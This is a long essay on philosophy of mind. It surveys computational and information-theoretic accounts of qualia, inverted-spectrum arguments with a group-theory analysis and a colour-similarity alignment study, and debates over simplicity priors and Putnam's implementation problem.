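Some philosophers and programmers think qualia seem mysterious because people don't know their own source code. In their view, a system that processes symbols but has little access to how it does so would describe its inputs much as we describe ours. If they are right, our perceptions may already be symbols, and a symbol processor that couldn't read its own symbols would draw the same contrast between symbols and qualia that Dai does.

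### Symbols that a program can't open

The computer scientist Gary Drescher compared qualia to gensyms in *Good and Real* (2006). In the programming language Lisp, a function called gensym generates a new symbol that differs from every existing one. A program can test whether two gensyms are the same, but it can't learn anything by looking inside one. The following system sees colours in this way:

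```
function see(light):
    kind = classify(light)          # the functions below can't access this
    if kind has no tag yet:
        tag[kind] = gensym()
    return tag[kind]

function same(a, b):   return a == b
function name(a):      return word[a]     # learned from other speakers
function parts(a):     return nothing
```

Suppose the system looks at a tomato, a strawberry and a leaf, and "see" returns G1, G1 and G2. It can tell that the strawberry matches the tomato and the leaf doesn't. If it has heard people call tomatoes red, it can call the strawberry red too. But if someone asks what red is like, it can only give the name and more comparisons. It can't mention wavelengths, because only "classify" handled those. The 1 in G1 only means that this was the first gensym it made. *Hard-problem agent* (Tomasik, 2014) presents a similar working program, partly inspired by Drescher. The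 program converts a wavelength into a "neural pattern", converts the pattern into a colour word, and reports the word.

This explains why red is ineffable for the system, meaning that it can't put red into words. It also gives red a kind of privacy, because a second copy of the program makes its own gensyms, so G1 would be meaningless to it. But an engineer could open both programs and compare their tables, so this privacy is weaker than the kind philosophers usually have in mind.

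Apparent simplicity is harder to explain. The system finds no parts in G1, but that is different from judging that G1 has none. In 1968 the philosopher David Armstrong proposed that people sometimes fail to perceive a feature and come to think they perceive its absence. A system that did this would conclude that red has no structure, although "classify" may have done a great deal of computation to produce it.

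One point in favour of this account is that some perceptions are much easier to describe than others. You can explain a square to someone who has never seen one by mentioning its four equal sides, but nothing similar works for red. In 1990 the philosopher David Chalmers suggested that this is because the visual system preserves a lot of information about shape but recodes colour so heavily that the speech centres receive only the resulting distinctions. When asked how two patches differ, we can only answer, "Well, that one's red, and that one's green." Chalmers thought taste seems strange for the same reason.

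### A program that reasons about its colours

Two gensyms can only be the same or different, whereas people can also tell that orange is closer to red than to blue. Buck Shlegeris followed a plan by Luke Muehlhauser to build a program that can make such comparisons. Muehlhauser (2017) describes how it works in *A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness*.

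A user tells the agent that it has "experienced" a colour by typing a number from 0 to 255. The numbers form a wheel, so 255 is next to 0. The agent stores the number, but a separate program called a theorem prover does all its reasoning, and the prover receives only the distances between colours. In outline, its axioms state that:

1. Each colour the agent has seen has one definite value.
2. Each pair of those colours is a certain distance apart.
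3. Other agents' colours stand in the same relations to one another.
4. Agents learn about the world through experiences. A false experience of something leaves an agent in the same mental condition as a true one, except that the thing isn't there.

The prover answers "yes" if a statement follows from the axioms, "no" if its opposite does, and "I don't know" if neither does. Suppose the agent has seen colours 20, 21 and 148. The prover is given that the first is 1 away from the second and 128 away from the third, so it can prove that the first is more like the second. It can't prove that the first is 20, because the same distances would result from starting at any of the 256 values and going round the wheel in either direction. That makes 512 possibilities, and the first colour is 20 in only two of them. So the agent concludes that its first colour has a definite value that it can't state.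 From the third axiom, it also concludes that another agent's colours could be rotated or inverted relative to its own.

The fourth axiom comes from the philosopher François Kammerer and explains why people think they can't be wrong about their own experiences. A false experience of pain would have to put you in the same mental state as a true one. But anyone in that state is in pain, because otherwise the true experience wouldn't be true. The pain would therefore be both present and absent, so the agent judges that such mistakes are impossible.

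Muehlhauser presents the agent as an illustration of illusionism, the theory that qualia seem to exist but don't. The agent is correct, however, when it says that its first colour has a value it can't express, because the number 20 is in its memory. It illustrates ignorance of a real fact about itself, which is slightly different from an illusion. The agent also claims infallibility, but Muehlhauser says that he and Shlegeris didn't do the extra work needed to make that claim clearly mistaken.

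Muehlhauser had hoped that a series of better agents would match human reports so closely that people would doubt whether anything more needed explaining. He gave this up after the first agent, because three or even five mechanisms wouldn't be enough, and an explanation of ten would be so long that hardly anyone would read it. Shlegeris also found the prover's logic too limited. It can't represent a belief that someone holds by default and drops after hearing an argument, and it can't express David Armstrong's step from not perceiving something to perceiving its absence. The agent therefore can't draw the inference that would make its colours seem simple.

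### Mary's room

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has always lived in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees a red apple, she seems to learn something. Jackson argued that if she does, some facts are not physical.

The system with the gensyms has a version of Mary's problem. It could store a complete description of its own code, including the line that makes a tag for red light, but reading that line doesn't run it, so its table has no tag for red until red light arrives. Armstrong (2019) develops this idea in *mAIry's room*, starting with two computable versions of AIXI that see each other's rewards as well as their own. Each can learn from the other's reward but acts only to increase its own. Neither would give up its future rewards to learn which policy would have earned it the most. So even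 these agents treat one input as more than information, although Armstrong thinks it would go too far to call the reward a quale.

Armstrong's second example is an agent that estimates how good each situation is and corrects its estimates whenever its reward differs from what it expected. The correction is smaller for situations further in the past. If a reward is 10 points higher than expected, the estimates for the last three situations might rise by 1, 0.5 and 0.25, starting with the most recent. When the other agent's reward is unexpected, this agent makes no such correction, because it treats that reward as one more fact about its current situation.

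Finally, Armstrong imagines mAIry, a neural network that has never seen purple. It can predict which node would become active if it did, and how its connections would change afterwards. Unless it can modify itself, it can't make any of this happen. When it first sees a purple flower, the node becomes active and the changes spread through the network, exactly as predicted. Armstrong suggests that this is mAIry's equivalent of Mary's "wow". If mAIry had been able to activate the node on its own, there would have been no "wow" when it saw the flower.

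Armstrong's explanation doesn't require Mary to gain any information in Solomonoff's sense. If a predictor gives the next symbol a probability of 0.999, seeing that symbol provides only about 0.0014 bits. mAIry could be that confident and still change a great deal when the symbol arrives. Armstrong concludes that qualia are real and physical but distinct from pure information. This is a good reply to Jackson's argument, because it shows how a purely physical system could know all about a state without being in it. But a thermostat that reaches 30 degrees for the first time also enters a new state, so the reply doesn't explain why Mary's new state feels like anything.

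### Computers that can't predict their own inputs

Sóstai's explanation of Mary in *Modelling Qualia with Physical Computers* (2024) is nearly the opposite of Armstrong's. Sóstai argues that what Mary sees surprises her because she could not have computed it beforehand, even though physics determined it.

In the argument, an agent receives camera images through software called Filter X. The agent doesn't know the filter's program and has to guess it from the images. This can be hard because any finite set of images fits many programs, and the filter may depend on something the agent can't observe, such as the temperature. The agent also can't list every possible image. A black-and-white camera with 320 by 200 pixels has 2^64,000 possible images, far more than the universe's roughly 10^82 atoms.

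Sóstai also tries to show that some filters are unpredictable in principle. One example turns an image green if a given program eventually stops and red if it runs forever. No general method can determine which programs stop, so no agent can predict every colour this filter would produce. But no physical filter could produce them all either, because it would have to establish that a program never stops before turning the image red, which no machine can do in general.

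Sóstai therefore adds an argument that no program with a limit of t steps can predict all the others with the same limit. Suppose every program has t steps to answer yes or no, and running out of time counts as no. If a program could predict all these answers within t steps, someone could turn it into a new program that takes any program's number, predicts what that program will answer when given its own number, and gives the opposite answer. Given its own number, the new program would have to contradict itself. Putnam used the same trick against computable predictors.

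Mary has had years, so she doesn't face such a tight time limit. Sóstai says a slower program can usually make the prediction in about t² steps if the filter takes t steps. For a filter that takes a million steps, a computer that runs a billion steps a second needs a millisecond to run the filter and about 17 minutes to make the prediction. Also, the theorem shows only that any given predictor fails on some program, which may not be the one that handles colour in Mary's brain.

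Unpredictability doesn't seem to be what matters in Mary's case either. A fair coin is unpredictable, but seeing it land heads isn't like seeing a new colour. People who have seen a thousand tomatoes can predict what the next one will look like, and it still looks red.

Sóstai uses the model to derive four features that Daniel Dennett listed as supposed properties of qualia. The agent's images are private and inexpressible because no other system can work out the filter's program. The agent is infallible about how things appear because it comes after all the processing. The images are intrinsic because their unpredictability comes from the system's own structure. The argument for privacy is weak, since an engineer could copy the filter's file to another machine without understanding the program.

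### Losing information on the way to a report

Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2024), in *Sources of richness and ineffability for phenomenally conscious states*, make ineffability a matter of degree. The richness of a conscious state is the amount of information in it, and its ineffability is the amount lost at later stages of processing. If X is the state and Y is the report, information theory measures these quantities as follows:

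richness = H(X)

ineffability = H(X | Y)

H(X) is the entropy of X, the average number of bits needed to specify the state. H(X | Y) is the average number that someone who has the report still needs. Suppose a person can see 1,024 equally likely shades, so specifying a shade takes 10 bits. If memory sorts the shades into 64 equal groups, it keeps 6 bits and loses 4. If the person then describes the memory with one of eight colour words, each covering eight groups, the report contains 3 bits, and the total loss is 7. For a single state x with a report y, the corresponding measure is K(x | y), which Maguire and colleagues also used to define edit difficulty.

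Ji and colleagues attribute some of the loss to working memory, in which brain activity settles into one of a limited number of stable patterns, called attractors. Different experiences can end in the same pattern, which erases the differences between them. *Now is the time*, a later paper on methods for studying experience, summarises two further losses. The discrete symbols of language can't capture an experience that varies in many ways at once, and listeners lose more because their minds work differently from the speaker's.

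Lost information explains why a description of a sunset falls so far short of the sunset, but it applies less well to the gensyms. If red and green are equally common, the system's state contains one bit, and the word "red" or "green" conveys all of it. By this measure nothing about its colours is ineffable, yet the system still can't say what red is like. The same problem arises with Mary, who could have a complete record of someone's brain as they looked at an apple and still seem not to know what they saw. Drescher's comparison does explain why there is so little to say about even the plainest red.

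### Models that compress

The neuroscientist Giulio Ruffini is more interested in how an experience is organised than in what people can say about it. In *Bridging Dynamics, Symmetry, and Consciousness in Brain Modeling*, he defines structured experience as the spatial, temporal and conceptual organisation of our first-person experience of the world and of ourselves as agents in it. In his theory, structured experience arises in agents that run compressive models, which are much shorter than the data they account for.

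A raw record of a cup making one full turn might consist of 360 images of a million bits each. A model that stores the cup's shape in a million bits needs only 9 more bits per image for the angle, for a total of 1,003,240 bits, or about 1/360 of the raw record. The model describes one cup turning, as people experience it, instead of 360 unrelated pictures. This compression works because turning a cup changes how it looks but not its shape. Mathematicians call a change that leaves something the same a symmetry, and *Compositional Symmetry as Compression* (Ruffini, 2025) explores the connection between symmetry and compression.

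Ruffini's theory could explain why the taste of coffee seems to come from the cup in your hand and to belong to you, since a short model of your sensory data would include both the cup and you. It explains less about the flavour itself, which remains after the organisation of the experience has been explained. The definition also refers to first-person experience, so it assumes that the agent has some.

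### Explaining the reports and explaining the experience

A phenomenal realist, who thinks that felt qualities are real, can accept most of these mechanisms but object that they explain only what a system stores, infers and reports. Porter made the same complaint about causal models. The gensym system reports that it can't describe red, but nobody thinks it sees red. The philosopher Georges Rey made a related point in 1983. He outlined a program with a logic, preferences, sensors and motors that would satisfy many published definitions of consciousness, but he considered it far too trivial to be conscious.

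The gensyms also leave out the seemingly obvious difference between seeing nothing but red and tasting nothing but salt. G1 and G2 differ only in being distinct symbols, and neither is more like red than like salt. A defender can add structure, as Shlegeris did with the distances between colours, so that the system's colours vary in ways its tastes don't. The realist will answer that this describes how the qualities are related, not what they are like.

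Illusionists reply that they don't need to explain the qualities, because there aren't any. Clark's *Why Qualia Aren't Like Unicorns* summarises their view as the claim that qualia are like unicorns, which people can have beliefs about although they don't exist. If brain processes fully explain why you believe in qualia, you would believe in them whether or not they existed, so your belief isn't evidence for them. Porter's simulated double was in this position, since it was just as certain as Porter but, on Porter's own view, wrong.

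Realists usually respond that an illusion of pain would hurt just as much, so it would be pain. Illusionists can answer with Kammerer's mechanism. The software agent also concludes that nobody can have a false experience of pain, but it derives this from an axiom about what experiences are, without being in pain. If people have a similar theory built in, they will find illusionism absurd even if it is true.

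The answer weakens any argument that relies on how obvious qualia seem. It doesn't show that qualia don't exist, because a belief with a mechanical explanation can still be true. The software agent's code fully explains its belief that its colours have hidden values, and those values exist. Illusionists need a mechanism that would produce our belief in qualia even if qualia didn't exist, and critics complain that they haven't described one in enough detail. The neuroscientists Marinsek and Gazzaniga, replying to a defence of illusionism in 2016, compared this to calling a magic trick an illusion without explaining how the magician did it.

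Drescher's comparison doesn't have to lead to illusionism. *The Content Hypothesis* also starts from basic representations that a system can't break down, but it identifies felt qualities with the content of those representations, which is available only to that system. Rapaport (2022), in *A Role for Qualia*, suggests that the physical implementation of a colour plays the role of red in a computational agent, much as certain sets play the role of the number 3 in arithmetic. Arithmetic works the same way whichever sets mathematicians choose. Similarly, the software agent's number 20 plays the role of its first colour.

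A milder form of illusionism is easier to accept. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano argues that the brain's internal models are never fully accurate, so any theory of something we know through introspection must almost certainly include some illusion. On this view, people may be right that red looks like something but wrong that it is simple. That would be enough to weaken the contrast in Dai's question, because a brain could perform something like Solomonoff induction on strings of its own internal codes while the person sincerely reported seeing colours and no symbols.

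## Whether relabelling the symbols could change the experience

If a brain runs on internal codes, it could presumably use any code for any colour, as long as it did so consistently. A LessWrong post, *Qualia are internal variables*, compares qualia to the letters in E = mc², which works just as well written as L = ub². Two people could then have different "letters" for red and never find out. The views described so far differ on whether those people would also have different experiences. Porter could say they would. timtyler considered a difference that nobody can detect vacuous philosophy, and infra-Bayesian physicalism does not allow for one.

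### The inverted spectrum

In 1689 John Locke imagined that a violet might produce in one person's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's, and vice versa. Both people would call violets blue and marigolds yellow, and would sort flowers equally well. Locke thought nobody could discover the difference, because one person's mind can't enter another's body to look.

*Inverting qualia with group theory* starts from a more extreme case, which Chalmers describes in *The Conscious Mind*. In it, your twin is physically identical to you but has a blue experience wherever you have a red one. The twin still calls blood "red", because your two brains do the same things. Chalmers finds nothing in the physiology of nerves that dictates which colour experience goes with which process. If the idea of such a twin is even coherent, experience doesn't follow logically from the physical facts.

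In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Inverted Qualia*, Alex Byrne (2025) points out that different cases threaten different theories. Locke's pair behave alike, so if they are possible, experience is more than behaviour. Refuting functionalism requires a pair whose internal states also play the same causal roles, and refuting physicalism requires Chalmers's pair. Byrne doubts that colour cases help much against functionalism or physicalism. Anyone who thinks inverted twins are possible because they can imagine them could just as easily imagine a physical duplicate with no experiences. People can also coherently imagine impossible things, such as gold with an atomic number other than 79.

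Sydney Shoemaker and Ned Block have a more careful argument. Suppose someone wakes up to find that the sky looks red and glowing coals look blue. They learn to call the sky "blue" again, though they remember how it used to look. Then they forget the change and behave like everyone else. If their experience is still inverted, someone could presumably have been born that way. Critics such as Dennett object that once the person has forgotten the change and notices nothing wrong, their experience may no longer be inverted.

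### What a swap costs a learner

Suppose a lamp repeats a cycle of four flashes, such as red, red, green, blue. The first two flashes share a colour, and the last two show the other two colours. There are six versions of this pattern, one for each permutation of the three colours. A learner who knows the pattern but not the version gives each version a probability of 1/6. The first flash could be any of the three colours, so it adds log₂ 3 bits of log loss. The second must match the first, so it adds none. The third could be either remaining colour, so it adds one bit. After that the learner can predict every flash, so the total loss is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits.

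Swapping the symbols for red and green throughout a string preserves every regularity and changes only the names, so induction barely distinguishes the two versions. The same is true of any simple re-encoding.

A learner needs a few flashes to tell the lamp's versions apart, because they are different strings. It needs no extra data to predict your twin in Chalmers's thought experiment, because you and your twin have the same brain activity and so the same string. Six hypotheses could agree about the whole physical world and differ only in which quality they assign to each symbol. All six would output the same data, so no observation would ever change the relative weights a Solomonoff inductor gives them.

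### What six inverted observers can do

*Inverting qualia with group theory* treats a colour as three numbers, for the amounts of red, green and blue. There are six ways to rearrange them: leave them as they are, swap two (three ways), or move all three round a loop (two ways). These form a group, which means combining any two gives another of the six, and each can be undone. A colour's orbit is the set of colours you can get by rearranging its numbers. The orbit of (9, 5, 1) has six members, so we can imagine six observers with identical brains looking at the same fruit, each seeing a different one of these colours.

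Identical brains have to do identical things, which limits what the observers can do with their colours. If f is a mental operation, x is what an observer sees and p is any of the six permutations, then

f(p·x) = p·f(x)

The operation must be equivariant, meaning that rearranging the colours before performing it gives the same result as rearranging them afterwards. Imagining a scene in grey satisfies this rule. Shouting "red" whenever the red number is largest breaks it, because two of the observers would shout different words when shown the same tomato, so their bodies would no longer match.

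Moving every colour one step round the loop, from red to green, green to blue and blue to red, also breaks the rule. Suppose you see (9, 5, 1) and your twin, with red and blue swapped, sees (1, 5, 9). The instruction turns your colour into (1, 9, 5), and you report 1 of "red", 9 of "green" and 5 of "blue". Your twin uses "red" for the quality you call blue and "blue" for the quality you call red, so your twin follows the same instruction by moving the numbers the other way round the loop. This gives (5, 9, 1), which your twin reports as 1, 9 and 5, just as you do. If your twin moved the numbers in the same direction as you, the result would be (9, 1, 5), reported as 5, 1 and 9, and the two of you would behave differently. The post reports an initial expectation, before this was worked out, that the rotation would be possible.

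The same rule determines what an observer can single out without outside help:

| What the observer has | Size of orbit | What they can single out |
|---|---|---|
| A grey, such as (5, 5, 5) | 1 | No particular colour |
| Only a direction round the loop | 2 | That direction or its opposite, but no particular colour |
| One colour that stands out, such as (9, 1, 1) | 3 | That colour, but no direction |
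| Three different amounts, such as (9, 5, 1) | 6 | The strongest, middle or weakest colour, or a direction |

An observer who has only a grey wall to look at can't obey "imagine red", because nothing in grey favours one colour over the others. An observer who remembers a tomato can, because the tomato supplies a convention that the structure lacks. The author added in the comments that observers can even swap red and blue in imagination, provided they can see or remember a red object and a blue one.

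None of this rules out inverted twins. The analysis assumes that the twins are physically identical, and realists never expected them to notice a difference. The author considers arguments from inverted qualia fairly weak, but conceded in the comments that the failure to find a severe problem was slight evidence for qualia.

### Whether structure fixes what realises it

One commenter defended Russellian monism. Physics tells us what mass does, such as resist acceleration, but not what mass is in itself. Russellian monists think that whatever plays such roles has an intrinsic nature, and that people know some of it directly because their experiences consist of it. The commenter compared this to chess. The rules define a rook by its moves, so a carver could change its shape without changing the game, but every wooden rook has some shape. Similarly, a quality R might play the role of red in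 our world while a different quality, R′, plays it in another world with identical physics.

The author replied that nobody could say which quality R is. Philosophers often imagine a planet where another chemical, XYZ, fills the lakes and people call it "water". A person there and a person here could have the same thoughts and still mean different chemicals, and anyone could find out which by testing the lakes. There is no such test for R. If you point at a stop sign to show which quality you mean, your twin can point at the same sign and say the same words. Joining the two brains wouldn't help, since any process that registered a difference would break the physical match that the story assumes.

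The commenter answered that people pick out R by having it, and that it is circular to assume that meaning depends only on public information. The author admitted that this might be circular but couldn't see how the alternative would work. The author argued that if our universe is a simulation, we can coherently wonder whether it stores numbers in 256 bits, but it would be odd to claim direct acquaintance with the answer. The commenter replied that R isn't hidden in this way, because it is simply how red looks.

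The semantic reply is convincing about language. Since every word and gesture has the same physical explanation in both worlds, no conversation can express the difference between R and R′. The monist is right that this doesn't show there is no difference. But the monist's confidence is no better evidence than Porter's, since a counterpart with R′ would be just as confident. The commenter held that intrinsic natures aren't idle because they make up the physical world. That may be true, but R′ would have made up a brain that says the same things.

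The author also asked why each body should have only one observer. If physics permits all six arrangements of the colours, perhaps six observers share every brain, and there is no fact about which one is the body's owner. The commenter liked this idea but thought it still didn't explain what makes a quality R rather than R′. The commenter came to see the exchange as a small reason to move towards illusionism, because physics has often succeeded by dropping differences that nothing could detect.

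*Hole Argument and Inverted Qualia* (Liu, 2024) applies an argument from general relativity to qualia. In general relativity, a smooth rearrangement of the points of spacetime, with matter and fields carried along, makes no observable difference. Liu concludes that the points have no existence of their own, and likewise that qualia are nothing beyond their roles. But nobody has ever seen the points themselves, while people at least seem to see how red looks, so the comparison helps only those who already doubt that they observe anything beyond structure.

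### Whether human colours are interchangeable

The six observers' three colours are interchangeable, but human colours don't seem to be. Sundström (2002), in *An Argument Against Spectrum Inversion*, states that the twins' experiences must differ in quality but have the same structure, a requirement that many critics think human colours fail. Byrne lists several obstacles. The most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues, so Locke's inverted person would say that the most vivid "blues" were the lighter ones, and others would notice. People can distinguish more shades between blue and red than between yellow and green, so exchanging those ranges would merge some shades. Dark yellow looks brown, whereas dark blue still looks blue. The psychologist Stephen Palmer found three inversions that avoid the problem with light yellows, such as reversing blue with yellow and black with white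 together, but they face the other obstacles.

Shoemaker and Block reply that their argument needs only some possible creature with more symmetrical vision, such as one that sees in black and white. David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon answer that every possible set of qualities must be asymmetrical. Even if Hilbert and Kalderon are right, their point applies only to an inversion that rearranges our own colours. It doesn't apply to R′, G′ and B′, which could be qualities nobody here has ever had, with exactly the same asymmetrical relations to one another as ours.

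Whether human colours have such symmetries is partly an empirical question. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, tested whether similarity judgements alone are enough to match one group's colours with another's. In an online experiment, 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people judged how similar two colours looked, over many pairs. The 93 colours made 4,371 possible pairs, counting each colour paired with itself. Nobody judged more than 162 pairs, so the researchers pooled many people's answers. They drew two separate groups of 128 people with typical vision and represented each group's colours as points in space, with less similar colours further apart.

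An algorithm then matched the two sets of points without any colour labels. Leaving out a smoothing term, it looks for the matching with the smallest value of

mismatch = Σ (D(i, j) − D′(k, l))² · Γ(i, k) · Γ(j, l), over all i, j, k and l

D(i, j) is the distance between colours i and j in the first group, D′(k, l) is the distance between colours k and l in the second, and Γ(i, k) is the weight the matching gives to pairing i with k. Suppose both groups put red 2 units from orange, orange 4 from blue and red 5 from blue. The correct matching has no mismatch. Swapping red and blue compares 2 with 4 and 4 with 2, so the squared differences add up to 8 if we count each pair of colours once. If all three distances were equal, all six matchings would fit perfectly, as they do for the six observers.

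With 93 colours there are about 10^144 one-to-one matchings, far too many to check. Kawakita and colleagues therefore ran the algorithm 200 times with different settings and starting points and kept the matching with the smallest mismatch. They repeated the whole procedure for 20 random pairs of groups, with these average results:

| Where the correct colour came among the matches | Observed | By chance |
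|---|---|---|
| First | 51% | 1.1% |
| In the top three | 83% | 3.2% |
| In the top five | 94% | 5.4% |

The algorithm did much better than chance on all 20 pairs, which is good evidence that human colour similarities have no perfect symmetry. If reversing red and green left every distance unchanged, the algorithm could not have distinguished the correct matching from the reversed one, and about half of the pairs should have come out reversed.

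The colour-blind participants' colours could not be aligned with those of people with typical vision. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, a companion paper on people and language models, reports a matching rate of 7.53%, or seven of 93 colours, even though the two groups' distances had a correlation of 0.57 when the researchers paired the colours by name. Two sets of judgements can therefore agree fairly well overall and still differ too much to be matched correctly without labels. Kawakita and colleagues conclude that red has the same place among the colours for people with typical vision, but a different one for colour-blind people.

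They call such a match a necessary but not sufficient condition for having the same experiences. In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen objects to press coverage that went further. He points out that language models can produce colour similarities that match those of normal perceivers, but it doesn't follow that the models see colours. The method could not settle the monist's question however many colours or participants it used. If everyone in one group had R, G and B where everyone in the other had R′, G′ and B′, the two groups' judgements would be the same, and so would the distances, which are the algorithm's only input.

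The judgements may not isolate the structure of experience. Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) reports that a related study found consistent "color qualia structures" in children and adults. Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, reply that models of basic colour signals in the visual system account well for such ratings, so the ratings can't isolate anything specific to qualia. They also reproduced the study's apparent differences between age groups by adding random noise to adults' answers. Kawakita and colleagues acknowledge that their participants' judgements may reflect concepts as well as experience. Distances also have to be the same in both directions, but according to *Quantum-like Qualia hypothesis*, experiments have repeatedly found that similarity judgements depend on the order in which people see the two items.

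Pooling also hides some real differences between individuals. In an experiment Byrne describes, 50 people picked the green that looked neither bluish nor yellowish to them, and their choices ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres. Two people with normal vision may well see the same leaf slightly differently, although ordinary tests can detect this kind of shift.

Brain scans give some evidence against larger differences. *Your red is my red, at least to our brains*, in Science News, reports that Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels recorded activity in the visual areas of 15 people's brains and used what the brains had in common to predict which colour a person was looking at. Bartels says the findings can't show how it feels to see red. But they make Locke's version less likely, since Locke supposed that differences between people's organs cause the inversion. Chalmers's twin has the same brain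 activity as you by definition, so a scanner would give the same reading for both of you.

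## Whether simplicity favours a physical or a computational theory of experience

When theories fit the same data, as they do for Chalmers's twin, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. The LessWrong post *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?*, a reconstruction of a talk by the blogger cube_flipper, applies this preference to theories of experience, using Solomonoff induction to measure simplicity.

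The two researchers who couldn't agree on how to record a minute of experience hold rival theories. On the computational theory, experience depends only on the brain's computations, so a perfect simulation of your brain on a digital computer would have exactly your experiences. The physical theory ties experience to a specific, fairly simple physical phenomenon, such as a pattern in the brain's electromagnetic field. Pockett (2012), in *The Electromagnetic Field Theory of Consciousness*, hypothesises that conscious patterns have a layered shape, with a negative region on top, then a positive one, a neutral one and another positive one.

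The post calls theories like Pockett's "physicalist", but many computationalists also think everything is physical. Infra-Bayesian physicalism would count here as a computational theory, because it is only about which programs the universe runs.

### The argument

The argument has five premises:

1. Solomonoff induction is a good standard for belief. If it would believe something, so should we.
2. To predict what we observe, we should use a model with three parts: a complete physics, a bridge that takes any region of space-time and gives the experience there, and a pointer to the region that is you.
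3. A bridge that works through computations is more complex than one that reads off a physical phenomenon.
4. Physical bridges fit our experience at least as well as computational ones.
5. Our theory of consciousness should be the same as our theory of bridges.

It follows that we should prefer a physical theory of consciousness, and the preference could be strong. Suppose the physical bridge takes 200 bits and the computational one 230. (These figures are invented, since nobody has written either bridge.) Both models use the same physics and the same pointer, so those bits cancel, and the remaining 30-bit difference gives the physical theory 2^30 (about a billion) times the prior weight of the computational one.

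The post's author likes the argument but struggles to accept the conclusion. They see consciousness as the problem of matching first-person perspectives to a shared picture of the world. A good enough upload of a person could help work out that match, which suggests a theory should treat computationally equivalent minds alike. The author also feels sure that pain requires something that wants the pain to stop, and a physical theory need not mention wanting. One commenter disagreed, saying a toothache feels bad on its own. Another replied that when the aversion is really gone, the experience changes so much that they wouldn't recognise it as pain.

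The author has milder doubts about the first two premises. The author prefers Garrabrant induction as a standard for people. It is an ideal for reasoners with limited computing power, and it makes more use of specialist theories for particular topics. It would still favour simple theories, which is all the argument requires. But Sterkenburg found the least support for the preference for simplicity in Solomonoff's theory.

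The author also grants that the shortest program might mix the physics, the bridge and the pointer together, though someone who analysed the program might still find the division. Mixing affects the arithmetic more than the author allows, for the same reason as with UDASSA's pointers. It may also help the physical theory, because a program that simulates physics already contains the electromagnetic field, so a bridge to the field need only add a rule for reading it.

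### Whether a computational bridge pays for every layer

A computational bridge also has to read the physics, and then interpret it. In a computer, electrical components make up logic gates, the gates carry out machine code, and machine code runs programs in other languages, which may run further programs. Computationalists don't think the number of layers affects the experience, but if the bridge has to define each layer, every layer makes it longer. At 1,000 bits a layer, an upload running under five layers would need 5,000 bits of definitions, and the odds against the computational theory would be astronomical.

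A human brain contains no machine code, however, so a bridge that predicts your own experience only has to interpret neurons. It needs the other layers only if it must also cover uploads. The complexity of those layers therefore counts against computationalism only if we require the theory to cover cases that nobody's experience has yet tested.

The physical bridge also requires interpretation. It must print a string that records what someone perceives, such as a red cup, but nothing in the simulated field is labelled that way. Pockett's layered shape would separate conscious fields from unconscious ones, but a bridge would also have to specify which of the conscious ones is red. A commenter argued that this requires working out the role a brain state plays, which means computing its functional state. One could instead store a list that matches physical states with experiences, but a computationalist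 could also store a list. A physical theorist might answer that the rule will turn out to be short, with each hue matching some simple property of the field. That would be a strong result, but nobody has found such a rule.

Another commenter thought the physical theory would be longer. In a future with advanced nanotechnology, someone might keep changing the material they are made of while running the same program. If a physical bridge needs 200 bits for each material, two materials need 400 bits, whereas one computational bridge might cover them all. The author replied that a physical theorist would expect the experience to change with the material, or would say the person is mistaken in thinking it stayed the same. The commenter had assumed that the experience stays the same, as the computational theory predicts, and counted that as evidence for the theory.

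The bridge adds bits even if experience follows necessarily from the physics, contrary to a third objection. Every digit of π follows from its definition, but a program that prints the digits from the millionth onwards still has to contain the number at which to start. Similarly, a program that simulates a universe and outputs one of the experiences in it has to specify which one.

A computational bridge may be able to avoid listing the layers. Solomonoff induction penalizes a program's length but not its running time, so the bridge could search through possible interpretations of a machine until one passed a test. The search instructions would be the same length for one layer or fifty. The hard part is writing a test that accepts the right interpretations and rejects the others.

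### The implementation problem

A physical system implements a computation when it carries out that computation. In 1988 Hilary Putnam published a proof that seems to make this relation worthless. *A Behavioural Foundation for Natural Computing and a Programmability Test* (2013) quotes his theorem that, in any stretch of time, every ordinary physical system open to outside influences carries out any number of steps of any finite state machine with no input or output.

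The proof works by relabelling. Suppose a machine goes through the states A, B, A, B while a rock warms in the sun from 20.1 degrees to 20.2, 20.3 and 20.4. If "A" means "20.1 or 20.3" and "B" means "20.2 or 20.4", the rock has also gone through A, B, A, B. Other labels would make it go through any other sequence of four states, and if the rock warmed for longer, its temperatures could be labelled as the successive states of a mind.

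*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) describes this as Putnam's public break with the computational theory of mind he had once defended. It concludes that computation is only an observer's description of a system, so being able to describe a system as computing is no reason to think it is conscious. Lerchner's *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) also denies that symbolic computation is an intrinsic physical process. If these papers are right, the search for a test will fail.

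Chalmers argues in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that Putnam's proof fails, but that it shows we need a better account of implementation. The usual repair is to require that the system would also have behaved correctly in other circumstances. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) gives the example of multiplication. A system that can be read as going from "3 × 3" to "9" once isn't multiplying unless it would also have given the right answers for other numbers. The rock fails this requirement because nothing in it would have multiplied other numbers. The bridge transform in infra-Bayesian physicalism uses a similar idea.

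Recent proposals add further conditions. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) requires physical structure for input and output, groupings of physical states that survive small disturbances, and transitions that match those of the abstract process. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) requires that an intervention on a variable in the computation have a lawful physical counterpart, which a list of labels for a rock does not provide.

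Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, objects that this makes experience depend on things that never happen. Bishop claims only that any open system reproduces the series of states a computer goes through in a single run. If the computer is conscious during that run, it seems odd that its unused abilities should make the difference between it and the rock. A computationalist can reply that those abilities are part of how the computer is now built, but must then accept that two systems could go through matching states and differ in experience.

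Counterfactual conditions may not exclude enough either. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a result by Sutter and others that amounts to a stronger version of Putnam's. If the translation between a system and a computation can be as complicated as you like, even tests that intervene on the system may not rule out a match.

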